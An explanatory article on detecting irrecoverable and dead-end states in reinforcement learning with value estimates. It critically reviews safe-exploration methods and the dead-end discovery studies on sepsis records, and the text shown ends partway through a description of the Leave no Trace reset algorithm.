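# Using value estimates to detect irrecoverable and hard-to-reach states in reinforcement learning

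## What a value estimate says about a state

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act, for example how to steer a robot, run a turbine or choose treatments for a patient. Most agents of this kind maintain a value estimate, which predicts how well things will go from the current state. This estimate might also serve as a warning. If it falls, a robot may be about to topple, or may have driven somewhere it cannot drive out of. But the robot may also just be far from its goal, so a fall in the estimate is not enough to show that it is in trouble.

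### States, rewards and values

A state describes the agent's situation at one moment, such as the position and speed of a cart. At each step the agent takes an action, the environment moves to a new state, often partly by chance, and the agent receives a reward, a single number that the designer uses to define success. A policy, written π, gives the probability π(a|s) that the agent takes action a in state s. Researchers call this setup a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the probability of each possible next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there.

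The value function V gives the expected sum of rewards from a state onwards. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks each reward for every step of delay. With γ = 0.95, a reward of 1 that lies ten steps ahead adds about 0.60 to the value of the present state. With γ = 1 delay costs nothing. If the run passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, and r(s) is the reward for being in s, then

V(s) = E[ r(s₀) + γ r(s₁) + γ² r(s₂) + … ], starting at s₀ = s and following π.

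The Q-function, Q(s, a), is the same expectation with the first action fixed at a and the policy in charge from then on.

Nobody has to wait for the end of a run to work these sums out, because the value of a state depends on the values of its neighbours. This is the Bellman equation:

V(s) = r(s) + γ Σₐ π(a|s) Σₛ′ p(s′|s, a) V(s′)

Here p(s′|s, a) is the probability of landing in s′ after taking a in s. In words, a state is worth its own reward plus the discounted average worth of whatever comes next. Learning algorithms turn the equation into a correction rule. After each step they compare the old estimate for the state the agent has left with the reward plus the discounted estimate for the state it has reached, and they move the former towards the latter. Over many runs the effect of a reward at the goal spreads backwards, one state at a time. Replacing the average over actions with the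 maximum gives V\*, the highest value that any policy can achieve from the state. (Many textbooks attach rewards to steps rather than to states. That would divide the positive values in the next example by γ and leave every comparison as it is.)

### A distant state and a dangerous one

An example environment has one goal. Reaching it gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and nothing else gives any reward. State F is 40 steps from the goal, along a path where nothing can go wrong. State D is next to the goal, but the single step to it succeeds only 13.5% of the time. Otherwise the agent falls into a trap it can never leave.

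With γ = 0.95, F is worth 0.95⁴⁰, about 0.1285, and D is worth 0.95 × 0.135, about 0.1283. Any learned estimate will have errors far larger than that gap, so for practical purposes the two states have the same value, even though F is perfectly secure and D is likely to end in disaster. With γ = 1, the values are 1 and 0.135.

In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) model a discount factor as a chance of ending, where the run continues with probability γ at each step and otherwise stops. Under this model, 0.1285 is the probability of getting through 40 steps with an imaginary 5% risk of stopping at each. Imaginary and real risks lower a value in the same way, so the coincidence arises because 40 steps of small imaginary risk can have the same effect as one large real risk.

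If the agent starts from F with a less careful policy that slips into a trap on 1% of steps, the value of F drops to 0.99⁴⁰, about 0.67, even without discounting. The drop is due to the policy alone, since a more careful one would still reach the goal from F every time.

| State and policy | V, γ = 0.95 | V, γ = 1 | Best policy, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| F, careful policy | 0.129 | 1 | 1 |
| F, policy that slips on 1% of steps | 0.086 | 0.669 | 1 |
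| D | 0.128 | 0.135 | 0.135 |
| The trap | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The reward matters as much as the other two ingredients. Suppose that reaching the goal gives a reward of 0 and falling into the trap gives −1. Then F has a value of 0 under the careful policy at any discount factor, and D has a value of −0.82 at γ = 0.95. The two values are now far apart, with no change to the discount factor. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, García and Fernández (2015) credit Geibel and Wysotzki (2005) with a risk measure of this type, which counts 1 for ending in an error state and 0 otherwise. They also point out that the agent has to visit error states repeatedly to learn it.

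Discounting also distorts values here, but in the opposite direction, by making a distant trap look nearly harmless. A state that is certain to lead to the trap after 40 steps has a value of −0.13 at γ = 0.95. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) uses γ = 1, with a reward of −1 for reaching a bad final outcome and 0 for everything else. An action's optimal Q-value, with its sign reversed, is then the lowest probability of a bad outcome achievable after taking that action. This probability is 1 for every available action only when the bad outcome is certain.

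Adding a large penalty for getting trapped to the ordinary task costs does not guarantee that a trap will score worse than a state that can still reach the goal. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (2012) gives a counterexample. Suppose the penalty is 100 and a state has a single action, which costs 1.01 and leads to the goal 1% of the time and to the trap otherwise. The state's expected cost is 1.01 + 0.99 × 100 = 100.01, slightly worse than the trap's 100. Raising the penalty does not solve the problem in general, because for any penalty one can construct a similar state with a higher action cost.

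A low value, then, means nothing until someone has stated the reward, the discount factor and the policy behind it.

### Four reasons for a low estimate

Suppose a monitor reports a low value for the state a robot has just entered. The goal may simply be far off. This is the case of F, and recomputing the value with γ = 1 exposes it, at least where the values are exact. (Some methods want this sensitivity, and read the value as a measure of distance.)

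A state's value estimate may be low because the current policy is weak. V measures the expected return under a particular policy, so a poor policy can have a value below V\*, but no policy can have a value above it. Similarly, the risk of failure under a given policy can't be lower than under the safest policy. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (2023) points out that a method that judges danger by the risk of its own task policy will therefore class some safe states as dead-ends, particularly where the agent has explored little. Evaluating a policy whose only goal is to avoid failure solves this problem, provided that policy is good at avoiding failure.

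A state may also be one from which no policy can recover, because the agent is already in a trap or on a slope that leads only into it. Warning systems are meant to detect this condition, which need not be visible in the state's appearance. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) includes two hazards with identical geometry that pull the agent inwards. In one, the pull stays below the largest force the agent can exert, so the agent can always leave. In the other, the pull exceeds that force, and learned reset policies fail because there is no way out to learn. Whether a state is recoverable therefore depends on the dynamics and the strength of the agent's motors as much as on the agent's location.

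The last cause is the estimator itself rather than the environment. In any problem of realistic size, a neural network estimates the values, and it outputs a number for every input, even one unlike anything in its training data. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht et al., 2026) gives the same warning about learned models of the environment, which are typically unreliable outside their training data. A value network's output for an unfamiliar state, whether low or high, may be right by luck but may just as easily be wrong. One common check is to train several networks separately and see whether they disagree.

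These causes call for different responses. A robot far from its goal needs time, while one with a weak policy needs more training or a better controller to take over. An unfamiliar state warrants caution and more data. Stopping and sending a person makes sense only when no policy can recover. V alone doesn't distinguish these causes, and they can also combine, as when a badly trained agent enters states that its data never covered.

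### Irreversible, irrecoverable, unsafe, dead-end

Four words for trouble circulate in this literature, and authors do not use them consistently. The ideas behind them do come apart, though.

An irreversible action is one that the agent cannot undo. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026) calls an action irreversible when, for every relevant starting state, no policy has any possibility of restoring that state from each outcome the action might have. An irreversible action need not be harmful. The rover that Moldovan and Abbeel model is stable on slopes of up to 45 degrees but can climb only 5 degrees without slipping. If it rolls down a 20-degree slope onto a plain, it can never return by the same route, but this does not matter if all its work is on the plain. When outcomes depend on chance, the definition needs thresholds. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) counts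 a move as reversible if it leads to a state that permits a return with at least some set probability, as irreversible if that probability is at most a second, lower threshold, and as neither if it falls between the two.

A state is irrecoverable when no available policy can get from it to a stated set of acceptable states. Whether a state is irrecoverable therefore depends on which states are in that set. The rover on the plain may be unable to return to the landing site, but if anywhere with sunlight and a radio link is acceptable, it is already in an acceptable state. An irrecoverable state need not end in failure. If the landing site is the only acceptable state, a rover that cannot climb out of a crater is in an irrecoverable state, but it might go on sending photographs for years.

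A dead-end is a state from which every policy leads to failure with probability one, though perhaps only after many steps. Fatemi and colleagues define the term this way for patients in intensive care, and pair it with the "rescue" state, from which some course of treatment leads to a good outcome with probability one. An agent can leave a rescue state by mistake, but nothing it does can get it out of a dead-end. *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (2024) gives the example of a car travelling at 80 km/h, one metre from the curb. The car has not hit anything yet, but under hard braking, at say 8 metres per second squared, it needs about 31 metres to stop.

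That paper calls the car's state "irrecoverable", and *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) uses the word in the same narrow sense, for a state that is not yet a violation but leads to one whatever the agent does. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) uses "unrecoverable" and "dead end" interchangeably. The 2022 paper also assumes that the violation follows within a fixed number of steps from any such state, so a planner that looks that far ahead can avoid dead ends as well as violations. This assumption is reasonable for a speeding car. Fatemi and colleagues do not make it, and a patient may live for many hours past the point where treatment could have helped.

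"Unsafe" is the loosest of the four terms. In everyday use it covers both states where failure is happening and states where it is one bad decision away, and the agent can often leave the second kind. If the same car is 35 metres from the curb, a driver who brakes at once stops in time, but one who hesitates for a quarter of a second does not. That state is dangerous but neither irrecoverable nor a dead-end. Papers also define the word differently. The 2024 safety filter uses "unsafe" only for the hazard itself, here the curb, while *Imagining the Near Future* also includes every state from which the hazard is unavoidable. Eisele and colleagues call a state safe as long as failure has not yet occurred, even if it is bound to. They call a state "viable" if some policy keeps the agent out of failure for a set number of steps with probability at least 1 − δ, for a small chosen δ. A car one metre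 from the curb is therefore safe by their definition and unsafe by that of *Imagining the Near Future*.

### Two early formulations

*Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues, 2008) was one of the first attempts to turn such distinctions into an algorithm, prompted by the problem of learning to run a gas turbine without wrecking it. The paper defines a transition as fatal if its reward falls below a threshold τ. A state is supercritical if no policy can guarantee that a fatal transition will never follow. A state is critical if the agent can still guarantee this, but at least one available action is fatal or leads to a supercritical state. Supercritical is a wider category than dead-end unless chance plays no part, in which case the two are the same. For example, if the best policy avoids damage 99% of the time, the state is supercritical even though failure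 is unlikely.

Their method has two components. A backup policy brings the system back from a critical state to a safe one. A safety function estimates the lowest single reward that the agent would meet if it took a given action and then handed control to the backup policy. For learning a backup policy they alter the Bellman equation so that it carries the minimum reward along the path in place of a sum:

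Q(s, a) = minₛ′ min[ R(s, a, s′), maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) ]

This form has no discount factor, so a disaster 40 steps ahead counts as much as one on the next step. The confusion between F and D therefore cannot arise.

They tested it on a small simulation in which the agent sets a fuel level between 0 and 1 and has to control a damaging vibration, the "humming". The threshold τ is −1. Under their equations, a state can be a dead-end even when its current reward is well above τ. With fuel at 0.8 and humming at 6, the reward is 1.2, but holding or raising the fuel takes the next reward just below −1. Cutting the fuel as fast as the rules allow delays the drop below −1 by only one step, as the humming rises to 9 and then 12.6 and the reward falls to −0.9 and then −4.2.

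In both of their experiments, the agent explored most of the safe region without a fatal transition. In one, the backup policy was learned from only 324 transitions recorded from a teacher and was worse than it should have been. The safety function therefore rejected actions too early, and the agent explored less. The weak-policy problem thus occurred in a working system, though the error was on the cautious side. The simulation has two variables and no randomness, so it provides little evidence of how the method would handle noise.

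Guarantees for efficient exploration usually assume ergodicity, which means that the agent can reach any state from any other by some policy. Physical systems are rarely ergodic. A crashed helicopter, for example, cannot take off again. Requiring every state to stay reachable would rule out almost all exploration, so Moldovan and Abbeel use a weaker requirement. They call an exploration policy δ-safe if, when the agent is interrupted at a random moment and a return policy takes over, the agent returns to its home state with probability at least δ.

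If the only reward is 1 for reaching the home state, the run ends there, and γ = 1, then the value of any state under the return policy is the probability of getting home from it. Because the agent does not know the terrain exactly, Moldovan and Abbeel subtract a correction for every action whose outcome is uncertain. This gives a lower bound on the true probability, which they need because checking the exact condition is NP-hard in general.

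Two of their small examples bear on any attempt to label states as safe or unsafe. They argue that safety is a property of policies, not states, because the risk depends on how often the agent visits a state. A crossing with a 1% chance of a fatal slip is an acceptable risk once, but an agent that makes it 100 times survives with probability 0.37. The other example is a place with two possible ways back, one open and one blocked, where the agent cannot know which is open. A return policy exists, but the agent still should not go there, because it would have to commit to a route without knowing whether it was the right one. In "no available policy", "available" therefore has to mean that the agent could identify the policy from what it knows.

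They tested the method in simulation on a two-by-one-kilometre patch of Mars, using real height data and scoring each run by how much it reduced the uncertainty of the height map. An ordinary exploration algorithm soon got stuck in a crater and scored 3,214. The safe explorer scored 7,680 with δ at 0.98 and 35,975 with δ at 0.70. The constraint helped exploration here because a stuck rover gathers no more information. When they applied the 0.98 constraint to their best guess about the terrain and ignored the uncertainty, the explorer did as poorly as it did with no constraint. They criticise Hans and colleagues for also basing safety estimates on a best guess. On a grid of 5,000 squares, the safe explorer took between about 5 and 11 seconds to plan each step, compared with 1.6 seconds for the ordinary explorer. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*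 (2016) later claimed similar guarantees of being able to return, with less computation.

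## Finding irrecoverable states in recorded data

A learning algorithm cannot be allowed to experiment on patients in intensive care, but it can learn value estimates from hospital records of what doctors gave each patient and how the stay ended. Researchers call this offline reinforcement learning because the data are fixed and the agent never tries an action itself. Such records usually contain too little variety to identify the best treatment. In their 2021 study, Fatemi and colleagues set the more modest goal of identifying irrecoverable states and the treatments that led to them. They named their method dead-end discovery.

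The idea came from *Dead-ends and Secure Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), in which Fatemi, Sharma and colleagues studied exploration in environments that have many dead-ends and give their first positive reward only far from the start. They call this combination the bridge effect. If a bridge is 20 steps long and a random agent has a 50% chance of stepping off the side at each step, it gets across about once in a million attempts. They assume that the environment signals when a failure happens but not when the agent enters a dead-end, which may be many steps earlier. To address this, they added an extra value function that limits how often the agent may choose each action. The 2021 study trains this value function on recorded data instead.

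### Why the value is a probability

Dead-end discovery uses two learning problems with the same states and treatments, and γ = 1 in both. The first has the reward described earlier, −1 for a bad ending (for a patient, death) and 0 otherwise, and its Q-function is Q_D. The second has a reward of +1 for a good ending (recovery) and 0 otherwise, and its Q-function is Q_R.

In the first problem, the rewards over a patient's stay add up to −1 if the patient dies and to 0 otherwise. Q_D(s, a) is the expected value of this total, so under any fixed policy −Q_D(s, a) is the probability of death after treatment a in state s. The optimal function Q_D\* belongs to the policy that minimizes this probability, so −Q_D\*(s, a) is the lowest probability of death achievable after a.

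If s is a dead-end, every run from it ends in death and returns −1, so Q_D\*(s, a) = −1 for every treatment a. Conversely, suppose Q_D\*(s, a) = −1 for every a. By the Bellman equation, each of these values is an average over the possible next states, where death counts as −1, recovery as 0, and any other state s′ as its own best value, V_D\*(s′). None of these numbers is below −1, so their average can be −1 only if they all equal −1. Every possible next state is therefore either death or another state with a value of −1, to which the same argument applies. So no run from s can reach recovery, and as long as every run ends, they all end in death, which makes s a dead-end.

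For other states the value splits into three parts, each of which depends on s and a:

−Q_D\* = P_D + F_D + M_D

P_D is the probability that the treatment leads straight into a dead-end, and F_D is the probability that it leads straight to death. M_D is the probability that the patient avoids both at this step but dies later despite the best possible treatment.

Similarly, Q_R\*(s, a) is the highest achievable probability of recovery. If every run ends in either death or recovery, then Q_R\* = 1 + Q_D\*, so Q_R\* would add no information if the values were exact. It is useful because the values are estimates. Fatemi and colleagues raise an alarm only when both functions cross their thresholds, so an error in just one does not cause a false alarm. But both estimates come from the same records, so a gap in the records can make both wrong at once.

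Their theorem also guarantees that some threshold separates dead-ends from all other states, but it does not give the threshold's value. If the best treatment from a state saves one patient in a thousand, that state has a value of −0.999 and is not a dead-end, but no one could distinguish it from a dead-end using any realistic set of records.

### Capping the dangerous treatments

The same values can restrict a policy. Fatemi and colleagues call a policy secure if it satisfies the following condition for every λ between 0 and 1: when a treatment leads to a dead-end or to immediate death with probability at least λ, the policy chooses it with probability at most 1 − λ. A treatment that does so 80% of the time may therefore be chosen at most 20% of the time. Nobody can check this directly, because P_D and F_D are unknown, but it is enough to require

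π(a|s) ≤ 1 + Q_D\*(s, a).

The proof relies on the fact that M_D cannot be negative. This means −Q_D\* is at least P_D + F_D, which is at least λ, so 1 + Q_D\* is at most 1 − λ. For example, if P_D + F_D = 0.80 and M_D = 0.05, the cap is 0.15, which is stricter than the condition requires.

A "secure" policy is less safe than the name suggests. In this example, a policy that uses the full 0.15 sends 12% of patients in that state into a dead-end or to their death through this treatment alone. The condition can also be impossible to meet. If there are only two treatments and each leads to a dead-end 60% of the time, the policy may choose each at most 40% of the time, which leaves no permitted choice for the remaining 20%. In a dead-end, every cap is zero. The caps make more sense as a way to narrow a doctor's options, which is how the paper presents them, than as a complete policy.

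The guarantee still holds with estimated values if the estimates for dead-ends are exactly −1, no estimate is positive, and no estimate exceeds the reward plus the average next value that the estimates imply. If the estimates for dead-ends reach only −(1 − ε), the limit weakens from 1 − λ to 1 − (1 − ε)λ. With ε = 0.3, a treatment that leads to a dead-end 80% of the time could then be chosen up to 44% of the time instead of 20%. Fatemi and colleagues acknowledge that the third condition may fail with neural networks, which tend to overestimate values. But they argue that finding dead-ends is a far smaller problem than finding the best treatment, because a dead-end leads only to other dead-ends or to death, so its value does not depend on the rest of the state space.

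### The Life-Gate grid

Fatemi and colleagues compare the estimates with a known answer in Life-Gate, a small grid world. The agent can move in four directions or stay put, and observes only its own coordinates. A run ends when it reaches a "life gate" or a "death gate". In part of the grid, a drift pushes the agent one square to the right 40% of the time, whatever action it chooses. Another part of the grid is a dead-end region, where the agent's actions have no effect. At each step there, it moves right with probability 0.7 and otherwise stays put, until it reaches a death gate. An agent seven squares from the gate keeps choosing actions for ten more steps on average.

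Training was stopped early on purpose, to leave some errors in the values. Even so, thresholds of −0.7 for V_D and 0.7 for V_R separated the dead-end squares from the rest almost everywhere. They missed some squares in the top row of the dead-end region, and in one corner of the grid an error in V_R falsely indicated a dead-end. A looser threshold of −0.2 on V_D gave an early warning by flagging squares from which the agent could still turn back, where an alarm is most useful.

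However, the grid was a favourable case. The agent could visit every square and try each action there any number of times, and the dead-end squares were known in advance.

### Septic patients in intensive care

For real data, Fatemi and colleagues used the records of 19,611 adults treated for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, at one Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012. Of these patients, 1,881 died. The researchers divided each record, up to 72 hours long, into four-hour steps and averaged 44 variables within each step, including blood pressure, laboratory results and age. They grouped doctors' decisions into 25 possible treatments, combining five dose levels of intravenous fluid with five of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure.

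The method uses three neural networks. The first compresses the history of measurements and treatments into 64 numbers, which serve as the state, and is trained to predict the next measurements. It uses the history because a low but rising blood pressure means something different from a low and falling one. The other two networks take the state and estimate Q_D and Q_R for each of the 25 treatments. All three were trained on 75% of the patients, with 5% used for tuning and the remaining 2,660 survivors and 282 nonsurvivors used for the reported results. Because deaths were rare, two final transitions from nonsurvivors were added to every training batch of 62.

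In theory, a state's value is the value of its best treatment. But the highest of 25 noisy estimates is usually too high, so the paper uses the median instead. A state gets a red flag when the median of Q_D is at or below −0.25 and the median of Q_R is at or below 0.75. The thresholds for a yellow flag are −0.15 and 0.85. These thresholds were chosen by comparing the values of survivors and nonsurvivors to find the best separation.

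The table shows how many patients were in a flagged state at each time before the end of the record. The yellow figures evidently exclude patients already flagged red, since a looser threshold could not otherwise flag fewer patients. The last two columns therefore add the red and yellow figures together.

| Hours before end | Red: nonsurvivors | Red: survivors | Red or yellow: nonsurvivors | Red or yellow: survivors |
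|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 0.0% | 0.2% | 2.8% | 0.2% |
| 48 | 2.7% | 0.2% | 12.4% | 1.7% |
| 24 | 10.6% | 0.1% | 24.0% | 1.5% |
| 12 | 14.7% | 0.2% | 31.8% | 1.9% |
| 8 | 17.8% | 0.2% | 33.4% | 1.7% |
| 4 | 22.0% | 0.3% | 39.6% | 1.8% |

The red thresholds also flagged some of the treatments that doctors actually gave. Twenty-four hours before death, 12.2% of nonsurvivors were receiving a flagged treatment, compared with 0.6% of survivors 24 hours before their records ended.

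Red flags are thus rare among survivors and become steadily more common as death approaches. But even four hours before death, 78% of nonsurvivors had no red flag, and 60% had no flag of either colour. The paper describes patients on red at 48 hours as already on unavoidable dead-end trajectories, but this result depends on very few people. The percentages for that hour fit a group of about 185 nonsurvivors, of whom five were on red. Survivors outnumber nonsurvivors nine to one, so a similar number of survivors may have been on red.

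How long a flag lasts is more informative than a single flag. Only 0.5% of survivors stayed on red for more than eight hours, compared with 32.6% of nonsurvivors for a similar time. In their first eight hours, 89.3% of nonsurvivors had no flag. The researchers interpret this as a sign that most of these patients did not arrive in a hopeless condition.

### Before and after the first flag

If patients enter dead-ends during their stay, something should change at about the time they are first flagged. To look for this change, Fatemi and colleagues took every test patient with at least 24 hours of data before the first flag, red or yellow, and 16 hours after it. They aligned the resulting 77 survivors and 74 nonsurvivors by the time of that flag.

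Before the flag, survivors and nonsurvivors had similar average values and similar scores on SOFA, a standard measure of organ failure. The values dropped sharply 4 to 8 hours before the flag. After it, they recovered slightly in both groups, then collapsed in nonsurvivors and kept improving in survivors. There was also a gap between the values of the treatments given and those of the safest fifth of the 25 options. The paper concludes that there is a critical point in care, that better treatments were available, and that the groups' similarity before the flag rules out the objection that they were different kinds of patient from the start.

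Some of this pattern follows from how the patients were chosen. No patient in the sample had been flagged before, so in both groups the values had to stay out of the flagged range until that moment and then fall into it. The similar SOFA scores are better evidence because SOFA played no direct part in the selection, but they cannot reveal differences missing from the records. The group sizes may be the most informative result. About half of these patients survived, so a first flag indicates danger but does not mean that death is unavoidable.

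The timing is also less clear than the paper's introduction suggests. The introduction says that the values capture deterioration 4 to 8 hours ahead of clinical interventions. In the analysis, however, the drop in value coincides with a steep rise in fluids and vasopressors, and the flag comes 4 to 8 hours after both changes. The paper favours the explanation that some of these treatments helped to push patients towards a dead-end. It is equally possible that doctors noticed a patient getting worse and stepped up treatment, in which case the network learned that heavy treatment accompanies death. Because the state includes the last treatment given, the network could learn this association whether or not the treatment did any harm.

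### Looking at the worst outcomes

Q_D is an average over possible returns, which Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi (2023) argue is too optimistic for decisions of this kind in *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They instead estimate the whole distribution of returns for each treatment and take the mean of the worst fraction α, called the conditional value at risk (CVaR). With α = 0.1 and 1,000 sampled returns, for example, CVaR is the average of the 100 lowest. Since CVaR is never higher than the ordinary mean, capping each treatment's probability at 1 + CVaR also satisfies the security condition.

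Killian and colleagues also changed training by adding a conservative penalty, which lowers the estimated values of treatments that doctors never gave in a given state. Without the penalty, a network can assign such a treatment an unrealistically high value, because the data contain no outcomes to correct the estimate. A weight β sets the penalty's strength.

They tested the method on a newer database from the same hospital, with 6,188 septic patients, of whom 836 died, and used one-hour steps instead of four-hour ones. According to the abstract, the new method gives warning 10 hours earlier on average and increases detection by 20%.

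The text of the results gives only maximum lead times, of up to 25 hours before death and up to 20 hours before the original method's alarm, depending on α. The 20% is a relative gain in AUC, from 0.663 to 0.791. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen nonsurvivor gets a worse risk score than a randomly chosen survivor, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The gain is considerable, but it does not mean that the method detects 20% more patients.

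The share of patients flagged at any point in their stay shows what early warning cost:

| Method | Nonsurvivors flagged | Survivors flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Original (yellow thresholds) | 40.7% | 11.0% |
| Distributional, α = 1 | 58.1% | 16.3% |
| Distributional, α = 0.5 | 77.2% | 34.0% |
| Distributional, α = 0.1 | 91.0% | 69.6% |

With α = 0.1, the method flags nine in ten of the patients who die, but also seven in ten of those who live. A method that gives warnings more often will usually give them earlier too, so part of the extra lead time comes from the more sensitive setting. The same is true of the Life-Gate test, where the new method warned three steps earlier on average.

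There is a mathematical reason to doubt that the distribution itself explains the gain. In this problem the return is always either −1 or 0. If p is the probability of death, the full distribution contains nothing beyond p, and

CVaR_α = −min(1, p/α).

With exact values, thresholding CVaR would therefore be the same as thresholding p at a different level. Killian and colleagues set the CVaR threshold at −0.5, which for α = 0.1 corresponds to a 5% risk of death, while the original method's threshold of −0.15 corresponds to 15%. Apart from ties, the two methods would rank patients in the same order, so any improvement in AUC must come from better estimation.

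Their own comparisons are consistent with this. Adding only the conservative penalty to the original method raised the AUC to 0.769, adding only the distributional network raised it to 0.774, and adding both raised it to 0.791. Either change alone achieves more than four fifths of the total gain. The new method also does better at α = 1, where CVaR is the mean. Distributional networks may well learn more stably, but that is a different advantage from estimating worst-case outcomes.

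The size of the gain is uncertain, because the new networks were tuned with 100 optimisation trials, while the original method is listed with its 2021 network size and learning rate. The new method's AUC stayed close to 0.70 with 25%, 50% and 75% of the training data, then jumped to 0.79 with all of it. That jump could reflect tuning on the full data or variation between training runs. Still, the new method scored higher than the original at every amount of data, but with too much conservatism (β above 0.2) it did worse.

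### Can records show that nothing would have helped?

In a dead-end, the patient will die under every possible policy, including those that use treatments nobody gave. The red flag is a much weaker test. By the theorem, even the best treatment in a dead-end has a value of −1, whereas the flag uses the median treatment and a threshold of −0.25. If 12 of the 25 treatments would certainly save a patient and 13 would certainly lead to death, the median is −1 and the flag is red, even though the patient could be saved. Fatemi and colleagues warn that red flags should not be read as mathematical dead-ends. They also expect their networks to overestimate values, so a true dead-end might score well above −1. However, the extra deaths in each training batch lower the estimates, so an output of −0.25 does not mean a 25% risk of death.

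*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* calls a state p-irrecoverable if even the safest policy has a probability of at least p of eventually reaching an unsafe state. A dead-end is the case p = 1. The sepsis results are also consistent with a lower p, so "p-irrecoverable" describes the flagged states better than "dead-end" does.

The existing data also allow a simple check. By definition, a dead-end has no exits, so a patient who enters one should stay on red to the end. The paper reports that 32.6% of nonsurvivors spent around eight hours or more on red at some point, but only 22.0% were on red four hours before the end, and only 13.9% stayed on red throughout their last eight hours. A good number of them must have come off red, so at least some of the flagged states can't have been dead-ends, unless the networks failed to flag the states that followed. The link with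 mortality is still strong, and the paper presents the long spells as support for its theory.

The study's definition of "death" creates a deeper problem. It treats a patient's last recorded point as death if the patient died within 48 hours of it. According to the paper, this point may come hours or days before biological death, and the deaths include cases where staff disconnected life support or a patient asked for treatment to stop. Suppose doctors judge a certain condition to be hopeless and withdraw care whenever they see it. Every such record then ends in death, and the network learns a value close to −1 for that condition, even if continued treatment would have saved some of the patients. The value would accurately predict outcomes under the hospital's practice, but it would not show whether patients could have recovered with further treatment.

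Fatemi and colleagues cite notes from patient records as confirmation that dead-ends exist. They print notes for three nonsurvivors, and all three mention "CMO" (comfort measures only) as a possibility or a decision. The notes do confirm that the judgment of experienced staff matched the network's output, but that judgment also influenced how the stay ended.

However careful the analysis, the records cover only what doctors tried. The 25 treatment options include doses of fluids and vasopressors but no choice of antibiotics or surgery, so "regardless of treatment" can only mean regardless of the doses of these two. If an untried drug would have saved the flagged patients at one hospital, but nothing would have saved those at another, the two hospitals could still have identical records, and no algorithm could tell them apart. Deaths also can't prove that a state was a dead-end, however many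 there are, although a single survivor proves that it was not. If patients in some condition had a 10% chance of surviving with standard treatment, 30 in a row would still die about 4% of the time.

Fatemi and colleagues accept that their networks probably extrapolate to treatments missing from the data, and they offer the median as partial protection. They suggest newer offline methods as an improvement, and the conservative penalty of Killian and colleagues is one of these. The penalty makes sense for a warning system, since a treatment without a track record deserves suspicion. But it makes low values weaker evidence of irrecoverability, because a treatment can then look dangerous just because nobody has tried it. Fatemi and colleagues note a similar effect in simple tables of values, where every untried treatment looks like a dead-end if all entries start at −1.

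The 2021 study leaves the problem of separating cause from correlation between treatments and outcomes to future work, and Killian and colleagues state that they make no causal claims about any action. The four-hour steps make causes harder to identify, because averaging hides whether a drop in blood pressure came before or after a dose within the same step. Later research has studied the length of the step itself, as in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025).

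The 2021 paper lists as limitations that its method was not tested on data from another hospital and that clinicians were not asked to review the treatments it flagged. The 2023 paper comes closest to a second test, although it uses the same hospital and shares two of the authors. In that paper, the original method, run with its published yellow thresholds, raised no flag for 59% of the patients who died. Killian and colleagues describe their own version as a proof of concept that still needs thorough validation. Both papers state that nobody should use the flags to deny a patient treatment. This is their most important caveat, because a hospital that withheld care from flagged patients would produce new records in which the flags looked even more accurate.

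Irrecoverability is much easier to establish when every possible outcome of each action is known, as in the planning problems studied in *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems* (2026). Value iteration starts with a value of 1 for failure states and 0 for all others, and repeats the Bellman update until the values stop changing. The final values determine whether each state has a policy that avoids failure, without a tuned threshold.

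Robots and vehicles fall somewhere between a planning problem and a hospital ward. Their dynamics may be unknown, but engineers can often measure danger at every step instead of waiting for the outcome. *Beyond Hard Constraints* describes a family of methods that make use of this. One of them, a 2024 method called FISOR, works from recorded data. It starts from a danger measure h(s), which is positive only when the agent is violating a safety limit, and learns

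V_h\*(s) = min over π of the highest h that the agent will ever reach.

If this value is zero or less, some policy can keep the agent within the limit indefinitely. For a car one metre from the curb that needs 31 metres to stop, h could be the distance past the curb. Its present value is −1, but V_h\* is 30, so the car is irrecoverable and will go at least 30 metres past the curb. Learning V_h\* from records still involves a minimum over policies, and the records contain no evidence about manoeuvres that no driver has tried. Engineers can try these on an empty test track, an option that hospitals don't have with patients.

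## Keeping an exploring agent where it can still recover

A robot that learns by trial and error can try the manoeuvres that are missing from the records, but some of them will leave it on its back or at the bottom of a cliff. A simulator can return the robot to its start automatically, and usually does so after every attempt. In a laboratory, a person has to pick the robot up, and it learns nothing until then. Several methods try to make such rescues rare by training the agent to estimate, depending on the method, how easily it can get back to its start, how likely it is to fail, or whether it is already stuck.

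### Learning the way back

*Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu et al., 2017) trains a task policy together with a reset policy, which learns to return the agent to its starting conditions. The reset policy's reward is high in states that resemble the start, such as a walking robot standing upright near the origin. The Q-function for this reward, Q_reset, estimates how well the agent could get back after taking a given action. Moldovan and Abbeel also required that the agent be able to return, but they used a model of the terrain to compute the chance of returning, whereas the agent in *Leave no Trace* learns Q_reset from experience.

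A round of training goes like this:

1. The task policy proposes an action a in state s.
2. If Q_reset(s, a) is at least a threshold Q_min, the agent takes the action and goes back to step 1, until the time for the attempt runs out.
3. If Q_reset(s, a) is below Q_min, the agent does not take the action, and the attempt ends there. This is an early abort.
4. The reset policy then takes control for a fixed number of steps and tries to return to the start.
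5. If none of the last N return attempts ended in an acceptable state, the algorithm asks a person for a manual reset.

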